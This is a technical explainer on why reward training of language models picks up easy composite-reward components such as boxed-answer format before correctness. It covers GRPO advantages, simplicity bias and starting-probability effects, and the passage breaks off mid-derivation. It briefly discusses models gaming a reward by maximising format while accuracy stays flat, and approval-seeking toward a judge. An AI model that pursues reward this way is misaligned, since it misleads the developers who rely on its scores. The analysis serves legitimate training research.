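# Why training learns the easy parts of a reward before the hard parts

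## Composite rewards and what it means to learn one part first

A composite reward is a training score that adds up several separate scores, called reward components, for the same piece of work. Developers of language models use one when no single check covers everything they want from an output. For example, a model training on maths problems might earn one point for putting its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, which a program can easily find, and another point if the answer is correct. Training pushes the model towards outputs with a higher total, whichever component the points come from. Often the format score climbs early, while the correctness score rises slowly or hardly moves. The total can then rise even if the model has learned only how to present an answer. It is not obvious why training tends to pick up the easy part first, or whether that early success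 interferes with learning the hard part.

Real systems have used rewards of nearly this form. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a reward that added an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. There, the boxed answer was part of the accuracy check, because a program has to find an answer before it can grade it. The format score covered other layout rules.

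In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reward training, Verma (2026) describes how a reward that combines format and accuracy can fail. The model cannot yet solve the problems, but it can easily learn to put an answer in a box. Its format score rises to one while its accuracy stays near zero, and the run looks healthy because the total reward keeps climbing. Verma attributes the failure to rewarding format on its own, and recommends that a well-formatted wrong answer earn no more than a badly formatted one.

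The chapter illustrates this with a chart of the two curves. The chart appears to be a sketch, since Verma gives no model, dataset or number of steps for it. The charts in neighbouring chapters come from particular runs: one whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, a fine-tuning run of 313 steps, and a run labelled C5 on grade-school maths. Verma mentions that users of open training tools often report a format score of 1.0 beside an accuracy of zero, so the pattern probably occurs. But the chart can't be used to estimate the speed or size of the effect.

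### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible output for a given prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. During reward training, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. A program scores these sampled outputs. A policy gradient method then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score for its prompt.

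Older methods train a second network to predict the average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it and compares several outputs to the same prompt with one another. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) writes out the usual formula for the advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

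Here $r_i$ is the output's reward, and the standard deviation in the denominator measures how widely the group's rewards spread.

Suppose the maths model writes eight outputs for one problem. One has the right answer in a box, four have a wrong answer in a box, and three have neither a box nor the right answer.

| Number of outputs | Box | Correct | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 2 | +1.89 |
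| 4 | yes | no | 1 | +0.38 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | −1.13 |

The eight rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a population standard deviation of about 0.66. The correct output is 1.25 above the mean, so its advantage is 1.25 / 0.66, or about 1.89. The four boxed wrong answers are also above the mean, by 0.25, so training makes them more probable. Because GRPO gives each output a single advantage that applies to all its tokens, the faulty arithmetic becomes more probable along with the box.

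Suppose that some steps later all eight outputs have a box, and still only one is right. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each boxed wrong answer gets −0.38. Training now discourages boxed wrong answers, which it encouraged before. The point for the box no longer affects the comparison because every output earns it. A component is saturated when the model almost always satisfies it, and it then gives no further training signal.

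If none of the eight answers were right, all eight outputs would score one point and every advantage would be zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes the same effect for a reward on correctness alone, which gives no training signal when all or none of a group's outputs solve the problem. Only the KL penalty then remains, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started from. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this penalty is zero where the two models give an output the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. The same objective also clips each update to limit how much a single batch of outputs can change the policy.

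The penalty matters more in some setups than in others. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001 in maths training. Open R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek's work, reported in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* that its runs were more stable without the penalty.

### Where reward training falls in the making of a model

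Reward training comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no habit of answering questions. Verma points out that, when asked for the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. SFT then trains it to imitate example responses. Preference training follows and uses comparisons between responses, either directly or through a separate model that has learned to predict people's choices. Training on tasks that a program can check usually comes last. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assigns formatting to SFT, style and subtle preferences to preference training, and performance on checkable tasks to the final stage.

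Developers do depart from this sequence. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reward training, without SFT. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, alternated between SFT and reward training, and DeepSeek added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based ones only in the last round. A judge's approval can thus be a component of a composite reward. Approval-seeking is behaviour that raises an evaluator's opinion of the output whether or not the output is better, and including approval in the reward raises the question of whether models learn this behaviour before they learn to do the work well.

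The model learns format before substance in this pipeline because engineers run SFT first. SFT is stable and takes little compute, and it trains the model to produce outputs that a program can grade in the later stage. The puzzle is why one component still rises before the other in a single run that rewards both from the first step. The starting model also matters. After SFT on boxed answers, a model may start with a format score close to one, which leaves little format to learn.

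### Earlier, instead, or still dominant at the end

The claim that a model "learns the format first" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, learning the easy part first means that the easy component makes most of its gain at an earlier step than the hard one. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), researchers trained one model on maths with a reward for correct answers and another with a reward for format alone. The two models' benchmark results rose together for the first 15 steps, and the researchers attribute about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. The format-only model then stalled and had barely improved further after 100 steps. So the model rewarded only for correct answers also seems to have learned mostly format in its first steps.

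The format score may rise before the accuracy score partly because of the scoring rule. Verma recommends a strict checker, which does not search the text for an answer if the box is missing. Such a checker marks a right answer outside the box as wrong, so measured accuracy cannot rise far until the model has learned to use the box.

Models don't always learn format first. In the forum discussion *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, a member of Open R1 described runs with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model learned both accuracy and format when training began with a warm-up, a phase in which the size of the training steps gradually increases. In one run without a warm-up, it learned accuracy quickly, but its format score stayed at zero. I would not build a theory on a forum comment about one run, but it shows that the usual order is only a tendency.

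A stronger claim is that the model learns the easy component *instead of* the hard one. This causal claim means that the model would have learned more of the hard part without the easy reward. Verma's account could not establish this even with measured curves, because correctness was already out of the model's reach. The run that stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps illustrates the problem, since it had an exact check on the answer and no points for format, and it learned nothing either.

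Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models on maths problems with separate scores for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tried several standard ways of combining the three. Some models became more concise and clearer while their accuracy fell. The fall is more informative than flat accuracy would have been, because accuracy would also have stayed flat if the problems were merely too hard. But the effect depended on the model, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three scores under the same procedures.

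Other runs show no displacement. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* added a small format reward to a reward for correct answers. The format score rose to about 0.9, and correctness also rose, from 44% to around 70%. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) omitted a format reward, on the grounds that it can maintain formatting without improving accuracy. This precaution reflects how practitioners see the risk and isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

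The remaining claim is that the easy component still dominates when training ends. Whether it does depends a lot on when training stops. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model that earned reward only for correct answers went from 7.1% accuracy at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150 steps. Someone who stopped such a run after a dozen steps could easily conclude that the model would never learn a component it was only learning slowly. Verma's own experiment with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, ended at 2.96 out of roughly 3 points on a mixture of correctness and format, so the model had learned both by the end, whichever came first.

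"Dominates" is also ambiguous. A model with a format score of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.2 gets five-sixths of its reward from format. But a saturated format score no longer affects the advantages, as in the second group of eight, so the reward's remaining effect on training comes entirely from correctness.

### What makes a component easy

The word "easy" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the rule itself is simple. A few lines of code can check whether an output contains exactly one box, and a model can satisfy that rule in the same way on every problem. Getting the number in the box right depends on the problem and takes a chain of working. If neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones (simplicity bias), a model could learn the box rule first because it is simpler.

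A component can also be easy because the model already satisfies it. Open R1's members found that Qwen2.5-7B produced boxed answers fairly consistently even when the prompt didn't mention a box. On this view, ease depends on the starting probability, meaning how often the policy satisfies the component before reward training begins. A component's starting probability can be low even if the component is simple. For example, a rule that every answer must open with the same meaningless string of letters is very simple, but an untrained policy would almost never follow it. Complex behavior can also be likely from the start, as with grammatical English, which most language models write nearly all the time although it follows no short rule.

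A part of the reward may also be easy to learn because of how the training algorithm assigns credit. A developer can give format twice the weight of correctness. Even with equal weights, one component may vary more between the outputs in a group and so have more influence on their advantages. Verma lists the collapse of a composite reward onto its highest-variance component as a known trap. The Open R1 discussion includes an opposite case, in which a simple rule earned no credit. lewtun reported that Qwen and Llama models learned the project's format almost immediately, while models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs) never seemed to. The cause was the template that wraps each conversation, which removed the model's marked-off reasoning before the scoring code received the text, so no output could pass the format check.

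Each of these meanings supports its own explanation of the order, and the explanations make different predictions when part of a reward is easy in one sense but not another. For instance, the causes of interference that Lu and Jiang list include a low probability of the best output under the current policy and a combined score that barely separates the best output from worse ones. Better SFT examples might fix the first problem, and changing the weights in the combined score might fix the second. The boxed answer is a poor test case because it is easy in every sense: the rule is simple, many models follow it before training starts, and in an early group of eight outputs it accounts for most of the difference between them.

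## First explanation: networks learn simple patterns before complex ones

The first explanation is that a model learns to box its answers before it learns to get them right because boxing them takes simpler computation. On this view, the details of the reward matter little. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where every training example includes the right output (its label) and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to that label. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first in this setting, but researchers have meant several things by "simple", and the best-known derivation is about something other than simplicity.

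### Strong patterns come first in a deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then multiplies the result by a second. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, but it does change how the network learns. The network is simple enough that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a formula for the whole course of training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

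Their analysis starts from the correlations between inputs and right outputs across the training data. A standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs and has a strength $s$. Suppose the network represents a pattern with one weight in its first layer, $w_1$, and one in its second, $w_2$. The pattern then appears in the network's output with strength $a = w_1 w_2$, which training should bring up to $s$. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, at the rates

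$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s - a), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s - a).$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight. By the product rule, $a$ changes at the rate $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - a)$. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and each squared weight is then the same as $a$. This gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

Since $a$ starts close to zero, it grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches $s$. Integrating from a starting value $a_0$ up to $s/2$ gives the time to reach half strength:

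$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.01$, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 0.75 units of time to reach half its final strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 2.30. When the strong pattern reaches half, the weak one is at only 4% of its final strength. On a chart, the two would look like separate stages of learning, although training strengthens both from the first step.

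The formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights start small and balanced, and the patterns don't compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights and got curves close to the formula's. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

The quantity $s$ measures how much of the data a pattern accounts for. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. This makes some answers worse for a while. Early in training, the network's estimate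 that a salmon can fly rises, because the salmon is an animal and one of the two animals flies. The estimate falls when the network learns to separate birds from fish.

Every pattern in a linear network links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. No pattern is more complex than another, so simplicity can't explain the order in which the network learns them. A pattern's strength $s$ also depends on the units of measurement. If a property stands alone in the data and is recorded on a scale four times as large, its $s$ is four times as large, and the network learns it sooner.

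### The best constant answer

Often the strongest pattern is what the correct outputs have in common. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks begin by giving nearly the same output for every input. With a squared-error loss, this output is the average of all the labels, which is the best a network can do if it ignores its input.

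They proved that deep linear networks must pass through this phase if the data have a certain symmetry and the network has bias terms, which are adjustable numbers it adds regardless of the input. A bias term acts as a constant extra input, which strengthens the pattern linking the average input to the average output. By the formula above, the network learns stronger patterns earlier. Convolutional networks, a nonlinear type common in image recognition, went through the same phase on tasks built from handwritten digits and small photographs. So did human volunteers who practised a category task over three days.

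This result is the closest parallel in the supervised literature to learning format first. Every right answer includes a box, so a network could learn to produce one even if it ignored the problem. The result suggests that during supervised fine-tuning on boxed solutions, a network would learn to produce the box well before it learned the arithmetic.

### The order depends on depth and on the optimizer

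A single-layer linear network has no second weight to slow its early growth. Saxe and colleagues showed that its patterns approach their final strength together, so the staggered order in the two-layer network comes from depth. The order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that developers have used for models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update so that all the patterns in it have equal size. In the two-layer network, $w_1$ and $w_2$ then grow at a constant rate regardless of their pattern's strength, and $a$ grows as the square of the time. Because $a$ reaches $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, the weak pattern finishes first.

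The table shows how long both patterns take to reach half strength, again starting from 0.01. The methods use different units of time, so the times are comparable only within each row.

| Network and method | Strong pattern ($s = 4$) | Weak pattern ($s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| One layer, gradient descent | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Two layers, simplified Muon | 1.31 | 0.61 |

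The same data can therefore produce either order, or none. A claim that "networks" learn one thing before another needs to specify the optimizer.

### Simplicity apart from strength

To show that simplicity matters in its own right, researchers have to make the simple pattern the weaker one. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) did this with sine waves in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum of ten waves, the slowest with 5 cycles across the interval and the fastest with 50. A slow wave is simpler because its value changes less between neighbouring inputs. When all ten waves had the same height, the network learned the slow ones first. The researchers then made the faster waves taller, with the fastest ten times as high as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first, even though the fast waves were now stronger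 and accounted for most of the curve.

A theoretical analysis, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), found that in very wide, shallow networks, learning time grows with the square of the frequency. At that rate, the 50-cycle wave would take a hundred times as long to learn as the 5-cycle wave.

The effect also appeared when Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two classes of handwritten digit images after adding a wave of noise to the labels. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on held-out images, but high-frequency noise did little damage to the network's best performance because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise.

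Part of the reason may be that many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. When Rahaman and colleagues slightly changed a trained network's weights at random, the slow waves were preserved better than the fast ones, which suggests that fast waves need more precisely tuned weights. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes related work that estimated how often randomly chosen weights would produce each function, counting only weights that fit the training data perfectly. These estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found the same function. That correlation is about the functions networks have at the end of training, so it is only indirect evidence that they learn simple patterns first.

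A network can learn a stronger feature before a simpler one. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. By most ordinary measures, the pixel is a simpler cue than the digit's shape. Yet with standard gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for a long stretch of training. The researchers attribute this to the digit being the stronger feature. When they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent's advantage over the Muon optimizer disappeared and then reversed, as one would expect if gradient descent had begun to favour the pixel.

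### From averages to finer statistics

Simplicity can also be a property of the training data. The simplest statistic of a set of images is the average image in each class. The covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together, is more complex, and relations among three or more pixels are more complex still. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks learn to use these statistics in order of increasing complexity.

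They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by making artificial copies of the training set, which they called clones. The simplest clone matched only the average and covariance of each class. Image generators produced two better clones, which captured progressively more of the higher-order statistics. The researchers trained the same network, ResNet18, from the same starting weights on each clone and on the real photographs, then tested every version on real photographs.

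| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct averages and covariances only | about 50 |
| First image generator | about 1,000 |
| Second, more realistic generator | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network did no better on real photographs than it would have if the training images had contained only averages and covariances. The comparisons at higher orders are less precise. No probability distribution stops exactly at third-order statistics, or at any higher order, so the generated clones can't isolate one order at a time. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two networks use the same features.

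Refinetti and colleagues worked out the mechanism for a single artificial neuron, which separates two classes with a straight line. The line first depended on the class averages, then turned as the covariances began to affect it, and turned again with the higher-order statistics. It stayed straight throughout, which shows that a model can come to use more complex statistics without its function becoming more complex.

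They also repeated the photograph experiment with a network that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. This network learned faster but in the same order. The result matters for language models because they have already had a great deal of training when reward training begins. Language models show a similar progression during pretraining. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), an earlier study of five training runs of a small GPT-2 model found that its predictions first tracked the frequencies of single words and later those of longer sequences.

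Simplicity bias can grow stronger as training goes on. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, the neurons that matter soon line up in a few directions, however many neurons there are. On data where the label depends on whether two features agree, this bias became stronger late in training.

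### Complexity as a price

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account that includes both simplicity and usefulness. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits, leaving out the unavoidable randomness in the labels, is

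$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of model $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example because the model predicts less well than the best possible one. The theory treats a trained network as if it had chosen the model with the lowest total cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits on every example, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and wastes none. Below 10,000 examples, the colour rule uses fewer bits in total. Above that, the bits saved on the data exceed the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe the shape rule, and the network should switch to shape.

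The benchmark that tests this uses images of handwritten digits, and the network has to tell whether the digit is 5 or more. In one scenario, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks with few training examples relied on colour, and networks with more examples relied on shape. In the other scenario, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour was useless on its own but gave the exact label when combined with a small watermark at the edge of the image. To use this combination, a network had to memorise 100 different watermarks. Networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had a lot.

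Marty and colleagues predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch features by measuring the cost of each feature separately. Across the configurations they tried, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colours brought the switch forward and a larger set of watermarks delayed it, as the theory predicts. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

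This is good evidence about which feature a network ends up using, but not about the order in which it learns features within a single run. The researchers trained each network until it stopped improving, and $N$ is the number of examples, not training steps. The order over training steps may match the order over increasing numbers of examples, since the single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied moved from simple to complex statistics both as training continued and as they gave it more examples. That result may not hold for larger networks, and the digit benchmark doesn't test whether it does.

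Marty and colleagues estimate a feature's description length from the extra errors a network makes while learning it, so a feature counts as simple if the network can learn it from few examples. This makes "networks learn simple features first" close to true by definition. The predicted switching points could still have been wrong, because they measured each feature's description length separately and then tested the prediction with the features competing.

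On this measure, simplicity also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn because the weights already contain some of the structure they need. A language model trained on many worked solutions might learn a familiar type of algebra more easily than an unusual layout rule. The first explanation then becomes hard to distinguish from the view that a model first learns whatever it was already likely to do.

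### Common patterns or simple ones

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Position*, a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics. Networks may just learn the most common patterns in their data, and those patterns may happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

Several of the results above can be read this way. The deep linear network learns patterns in order of how much of the data they account for. In text, a three-word sequence can never be more common than either two-word sequence inside it, so a network that learned strictly by frequency would also learn short sequences before the longer ones that contain them. For images, *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed that classifiers favour functions that vary slowly with their input, and found that this bias is sensitive to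 the slow variation that dominates natural images.

The sine-wave experiment is harder to explain this way, because every wave was present across the whole interval and the fast ones were larger. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran an even more direct test in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They gave a four-layer network strings of 32 binary digits and trained it to produce two outputs. One had to copy a particular digit, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The network learned to copy the digit almost at once and learned the odd-or-even rule much later, eventually getting both right. The two features were statistically independent and both were present in every example, so how often each occurred can't explain the delay.

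Someone defending the objection could reply that the copied digit is still "stronger" because it correlates perfectly with one input. If the digits are random, the odd-or-even answer has no correlation with any one of its four inputs, or with any two or three of them. But the defender would then be giving up the original point, because a pattern that appears only when all four inputs are considered together is complex in exactly the sense used in the first explanation.

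A bigger problem for the first explanation is that the network already represented the easy digit before any training. Lampinen and colleagues report that a simple linear readout could recover the digit from the untrained network's internal activity with at least 98% accuracy. So even this carefully balanced experiment doesn't separate the effect of a feature's simplicity from the effect of its being present before training.

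The separate outputs also kept the network from using the easy feature in place of the hard one. When a network can use either feature for a single output, learning the easy one might prevent it from learning the hard one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports this effect for its combined MNIST-CIFAR images, and the theory of gradient starvation also proposes it. Such interference is a separate question from the order in which features are learned.

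### When the model writes its own training data

In supervised training on worked solutions, every example contains both the box and the right number. The model may assign the right number almost no probability at first, but the example still shows it what to write. In reward training, the model has to produce the right number itself.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares supervised learning with policy-gradient training on a small problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation has one right action. Let $u$ be the probability that the policy picks the right action in a given situation. With supervised learning, the size of the update for that situation is proportional to $1 - u$. With a policy gradient on the model's own samples, it is proportional to $u(1 - u)$. The extra factor of $u$ appears because the right action earns a reward only as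 often as the policy tries it. At $u = 0.01$, where the policy is almost always wrong, the supervised factor is 0.99, close to its maximum, while the policy-gradient factor is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller.

Schaul and colleagues also made the two situations share a weight, so that progress on one tended to set back the other. Under the policy gradient, many runs learned one situation, stalled on a long plateau, and then learned the other. When the network trained on labels, the plateaus disappeared even though the interference was the same. They also disappeared when the training data came from random actions instead of the policy's own. Both situations were equally simple, so complexity did not determine which one a run learned first.

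A staggered pair of learning curves in a reward-training run is therefore weak evidence for simplicity bias. The equation for the deep linear network, $2a(s - a)$, also contains a factor for what the network has already learned, so its learning also starts slowly and then rises rapidly. That factor comes from the network's second layer, whereas in reward training sampling alone is enough to produce it.

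The supervised theories also assume a fixed dataset, described by the strength $s$ of a pattern and the number of examples $N$. In reward training, the dataset consists of the model's latest outputs, so it changes whenever the policy does. Consider a rule that every answer must open with the same meaningless string. A model would probably learn the string very early from examples, since every right output starts with it, but it could learn nothing about the string from reward alone until it wrote it by chance.

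## Second explanation: reward training strengthens what the model already does

A reward can act only on what a model writes. Reward training makes existing behaviour more frequent, and it works faster on behaviour that is already common. A model should therefore learn the parts of a composite reward in order of how likely it was to satisfy each one before training, starting with the most likely. On this view, a model first learns to box its answers because it was already boxing many of them.

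### How fast an output's score grows

A language model computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that applies the softmax to whole outputs. Let $s_y$ be the score of output $y$, $\pi(y)$ its probability and $r(y)$ its reward. The policy's average reward is $V = \sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$, and the gradient measures how $V$ responds to each score. Raising $s_y$ increases $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other probability $\pi(z)$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(z)$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

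$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,(r(y) - V).$$

The bracket is the output's advantage, $A(y)$. Suppose that the outputs are unrelated, meaning that a change in the weights can move one output's score without moving any other. Each score then grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y).$$

Part of this is intuitive, because an output that the policy writes twice as often gets twice as many updates. But the derivation doesn't rely on sampling. Even a method that used every possible output in each update would adjust the rare ones slowly, since a small change in the score of a very improbable output hardly affects the average reward.

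Suppose a policy gives one mediocre output a probability of 0.2 and the best output a probability of 0.001. The rewards are those Shang and colleagues use in their simulations.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth rate of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 1.638 | 0.0016 |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.438 | 0.2876 |
| All others together | 0.799 | −1 | −0.362 | negative |

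The average reward is −0.638. The best output has the larger advantage, but the mediocre output's score grows about 176 times faster. For its score to grow as fast, the best output would need a reward of about 240 instead of 1.

The best output's probability may fall even while its score rises, because all the probabilities have to add up to one. If the remaining 0.799 is spread over many wrong answers, the mediocre output's rise lowers the best output's probability faster than the best output's own score raises it. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time.

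The same rule holds for whole behaviours. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture of several fixed policies in which reward training adjusts the weight of each. Among policies that earn the same top reward, those that start with more weight gain weight faster. So training can favour one of two equally rewarded behaviours only because it was more common at the start.

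### Two components with separate parameters

A box and a right answer aren't rival outputs, since one output can have both. A second illustration fits composite rewards better. Suppose that a policy satisfies each component independently, and that a separate parameter $\theta$ controls the probability $p$ of each one through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A component with weight $w$ then adds $wp$ to the average reward. Because $p$ responds to $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the gradient moves $\theta$ at the rate $w\,p(1-p)$. To find the change in $p$ itself, multiply by $p(1-p)$ again:

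$$\frac{dp}{dt} = w\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half gives the time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{w}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

Suppose the easy component starts at 0.3 and the hard one at 0.01.

| Component | Starting probability | Weight | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 1 | 108 |
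| Hard | 0.01 | 4 | 27 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 30 | 3.6 |

With equal weights, the hard component takes 30 times as long to learn as the easy one. If a developer quadrupled the hard component's weight, it would still take 7.5 times as long, and the two would take equally long only if its weight were about 30 times larger. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast for any real run, where the components share nearly all of the network's parameters.

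When $p_0$ is small, the term $1/p_0$ accounts for almost all of the learning time, so halving the starting probability roughly doubles that time. The deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues is much less sensitive to its starting point because its learning time depends on the logarithm of the starting value. A pattern of strength 1 takes only about five times as long to learn from 0.01 as from 0.3. Supervised learning on this example is similar. If every training example showed the model the right behaviour, the two components would take about 1.4 and 5.6 units of time, a ratio of four instead of 30.

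A KL penalty can turn the delay into a lasting gap. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty multiplies the starting probability of every output by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a component is worth one point, this multiplies the odds of satisfying it by $e^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 3$ the odds rise about twentyfold, which raises the probability of satisfying the easy component from 0.3 to 0.90 but the hard one only from 0.01 to 0.17, however long training continues. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general version of this result, in which the shift in a behaviour scales with $p(1-p)$ under the starting policy. Behaviours that the model almost never or almost always shows therefore change little unless the reward pressure is strong. In maths runs with little or no KL penalty, this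 limit is weak or absent.

### What sampling adds

Both illustrations assume an exact gradient, computed over every possible output. Real training samples only a few outputs per prompt, and a component affects the comparison within a group only if some outputs satisfy it and others don't. If each output satisfies the component with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ outputs is $1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$. With eight outputs, the chance is about 94% for a component that the policy satisfies 30% of the time, but only about 8% for one that it satisfies 1% of the time. In a batch of 64 prompts, about 60 groups would provide information about the easy component and only about five about the hard one.

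This doesn't bias the plain gradient. In the few groups that contain a hard success, that success gets a large advantage, and over many batches the average update matches the formulas above. But the updates for the hard component arrive irregularly, and between them the easy component keeps changing the weights that both depend on. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much the rare groups count and is central to the third explanation.

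When a behaviour is very rare, sampling can turn slow learning into no learning. If the policy gets a problem right once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, would produce 153,600 outputs and, at the starting rate, one or two successes on average. About one such run in five would contain none. Even in those runs, the exact gradient would be tiny but would still point in the right direction.

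Larger groups help, since outputs in a group of 64 would vary on the 1% component about 47% of the time, but they don't remove the effect of starting probability, which is also present in the exact gradient. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) finds that ordinary policy gradients put too much of each update into prompts the policy already handles well, even with infinitely many samples. Osband's alternative gives more weight to a successful output if the policy assigned it a low probability. This moves the average update closer to that of supervised learning, and the gains in the experiments were larger on harder tasks. The order of learning may therefore depend on the standard policy gradient rather than on training from rewards in general.

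### One component at a time

In 2019, Schaul and colleagues gave an early account of reinforcement learners learning the components of an objective one after another, an effect they called ray interference. It occurs only when learning is slow wherever performance is low and the components compete for the same weights.

In their problem with two situations, each situation needs a different action, but the shared weight makes the same action more likely in both. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the chances of acting correctly, the first component changes at the rate

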